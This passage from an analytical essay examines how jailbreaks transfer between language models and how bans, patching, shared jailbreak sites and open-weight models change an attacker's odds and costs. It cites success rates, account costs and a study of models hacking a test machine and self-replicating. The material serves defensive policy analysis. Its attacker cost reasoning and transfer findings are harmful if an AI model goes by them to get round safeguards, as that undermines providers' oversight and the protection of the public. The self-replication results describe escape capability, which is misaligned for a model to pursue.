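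Text jailbreaks transfer better, but the rates vary widely. *ContextualJailbreak* took 40 jailbreaks that had worked fully on gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, and sent them unchanged to hosted models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller downloadable model, and sent them to a range of other models.

| Study | OpenAI's model | Google's model | Anthropic's models |
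|---|---|---|---|
| *ContextualJailbreak* | GPT-5: 70% | Gemini 3 Flash: 70% | Claude Opus 4.7: 17.5%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 15% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4.1: 29.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 36.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 20.8% |

The 70% figures need some caution because the study counted a jailbreak as successful if a judge scored the reply 4 or 5 for harm on a scale of 0 to 5. Only 17.5% of the jailbreaks got a 5 on GPT-5. The judge was also gpt-oss-120B, the model on which the researchers had found the jailbreaks. In Wu and colleagues' study, the starting prompts already worked 16% to 40% of the time on a group of small downloadable models, so tuning may account for only part of that study's success rates. Neither study isolated why Claude resisted better. Wu and colleagues mention filters around the hosted models, model size and safety training as possible reasons.

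Transfer depends heavily on which model the attacker starts from. In *ContextualJailbreak*, jailbreaks found on gpt-oss-120B worked 70% of the time on Qwen3-8B, but those found on Qwen3-8B worked only 2% of the time on gpt-oss-120B. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Training the first model on the second one's replies to harmless prompts increased this similarity. A service that counts flagged queries would miss these prompts, although a company might notice their volume, as Anthropic did with distillation.

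### What bans can do about transfer

A transfer attack improves the attacker's odds before the first query. Suppose each prompt has a 17.5% chance of success, as on Claude Opus 4.7, and the service flags every failure. The attacker would succeed 17.5% of the time if the service closed the account at the first flag, 44% at the third and 85% at the tenth. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that works once in a thousand tries, the chance was 2% at ten flags, even though the service flagged only half the attempts.

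This assumes that every new prompt has the same independent chance of working, which probably overstates the attacker's success. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested GCG, the older string-tuning attack, on hosted models. It succeeded on 12.7% of requests to GPT-4o with one attempt and 15% with all the attempts the test allowed. On Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 1.3% and 2%. Bans would do little to limit an attack like this, because most of its successes come on the first try. For another attack in the same tests, more attempts raised the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 from 12% to 44%, so an early ban would limit it much more.

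Attackers also can't tell from tests on their own models which prompts will transfer. Wu and colleagues tuned one set of prompts for maximum success on the Qwen model and another for places where its behaviour changed easily. The first set generally did better on Qwen, but the second did better on every other model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (25.5% against 16.1%). To find out what works on the hosted model, an attacker has to query it, and the service can flag those queries.

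*Climbing the Hill* (2026), a study of prompt injection, shows how much an attacker can gain from querying the target model. Researchers trained a language model to write attacks against GPT-5.6 Terra. Its attacks succeeded 6.1% of the time within ten attempts before the last stage of training and 45% after it. Without any training against GPT-5.6 Sol, a more robust and expensive model, the attacker succeeded against it 7.3% of the time within ten attempts. The researchers couldn't afford to train it against Sol because they would have had to pay for each query. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, but the results suggest that a company benefits from forcing attackers to rely only on attacks developed against other models.

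### Reusing a jailbreak that someone else found

Finding a universal jailbreak takes many queries, but using one takes few. In the earlier example, an ordinary attacker who repeated the search that Davies and colleagues ran against Anthropic's classifiers would use up 6,600 accounts, which would cost about $1,700 at 26 cents each. If 1,000 people then used the jailbreak, that would come to $1.70 per person. They would need only a few queries per question, and if the jailbreak's wording were rarely flagged, they could get hundreds of answers before losing an account.

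People have shared jailbreaks since the early days of ChatGPT. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. Users uploaded universal jailbreaks, which the site published after a brief check, and other users voted on whether they worked. A visitor could therefore pick a popular prompt instead of testing many themselves. Voters had already made the failed attempts, a few each, from many different accounts.

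Publishing a jailbreak also helps the company, because its staff can read the same website. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes judging a jailbreak's severity partly by its "diffusion", or how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Diffusion ranges from a method that only one expert team can use to a prompt that anyone can copy. A closely held jailbreak will probably last longer but serve fewer people.

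The cost of finding a reusable jailbreak now varies greatly between models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated costs for four models that differed by a factor of more than 100. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less. Experts can still find one quickly. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

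A shared jailbreak can also stop working when people move to a newer model. *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal*, a forum post, tests one jailbreak on many models with 179 harmful prompts. The jailbreak worked 99.4% of the time on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, but only 20% of the time on the newer Kimi K3. Letting the models reason at length before answering cut these rates to 23.5% and zero. Reasoning didn't always help, and it made Google's Gemini 2.5 models less safe.

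### How quickly companies patch

Once a company learns of a jailbreak, it can train its filters to recognise it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, but that outsiders can't see how quickly they respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each fix takes. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of the companies.

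Some reports may never reach the people who could act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks that involve biological or chemical weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Those agreements don't clearly let a researcher warn other companies, so a jailbreak that works on several companies' models could remain usable on one after the researcher has helped fix it on another.

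The best-documented fix, for Claude Fable 5, is an unusual case. Within days of the model's release in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic called the flaw a potential narrow jailbreak, meaning that it didn't work across many kinds of request. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed export controls on 12 June, and the company suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the jailbreak requests, and that this filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The 19-day suspension included talks with the government, so it doesn't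 show how long the technical work took.

Fixing one jailbreak may leave many others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them, which found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. They also argue that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples, but Google says such problems need long-term work. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, a company that patches quickly can force attackers to look for a new kind of jailbreak each time.

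Patching and bans are more useful together, because patches make attackers repeat their search and bans make them buy new accounts each time. If a company patched a jailbreak's wording once a month and each new search used up 6,600 accounts, an attacker would need about 79,000 accounts a year to keep a working jailbreak. At 26 cents each, they would cost around $20,600, which a criminal group could probably afford but many individuals couldn't. A company that keeps logs could also search them for the wording to find accounts that had used it before anyone reported it.

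### Using an open-weight model instead

An attacker who can get the same help from a downloadable model has no reason to risk an account. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough for most tasks in existing safety tests. With a simple jailbreak, even weak models mostly scored above 80% on questions about chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime from HarmBench, a common test. Banning someone for asking such questions may protect a company's reputation, but it does little to keep them from getting the answers.

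The hosted model matters more when a task is too hard for downloadable models, as with the 50 biology questions Brown and colleagues used to test decomposition. But downloadable models are catching up on some hacking tasks. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers asked models to break into a test computer and get a copy of a language model running on it. The table leaves out runs in which a model refused, including more than half of GPT-5.4's runs.

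| Model | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Hosted | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Hosted | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Hosted | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Hosted | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Hosted | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Downloadable | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Downloadable | 33% |

By May 2026, downloadable models were doing better on this test than the leading hosted models of a year earlier. A ban from Claude Opus 4.6 would still have deprived an attacker of the strongest help, but perhaps only for about a year if other abilities spread at the same pace. This estimate is rough because the test covered only one target computer. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, similarly scores the downloadable GLM-5.2 within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on its capability index, but far below Claude Sonnet 5 on security.

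The success rate per run can also overstate the hosted model's advantage, because no AI company notices failed attempts on a downloaded model. With a 33% chance of success per run, Qwen3.6-27B would succeed at least once in ten independent runs about 98% of the time. A real target might still notice the failed break-ins.

Extra attempts help much less when the weaker model lacks the knowledge. Someone who asks it a hard biology question ten times may get ten wrong answers, or one right answer that they can't distinguish from the rest. A hacker can see whether a program works, but a novice in biology has no quick way to check an answer. Account enforcement on a hosted model therefore probably protects more in biology than in hacking.
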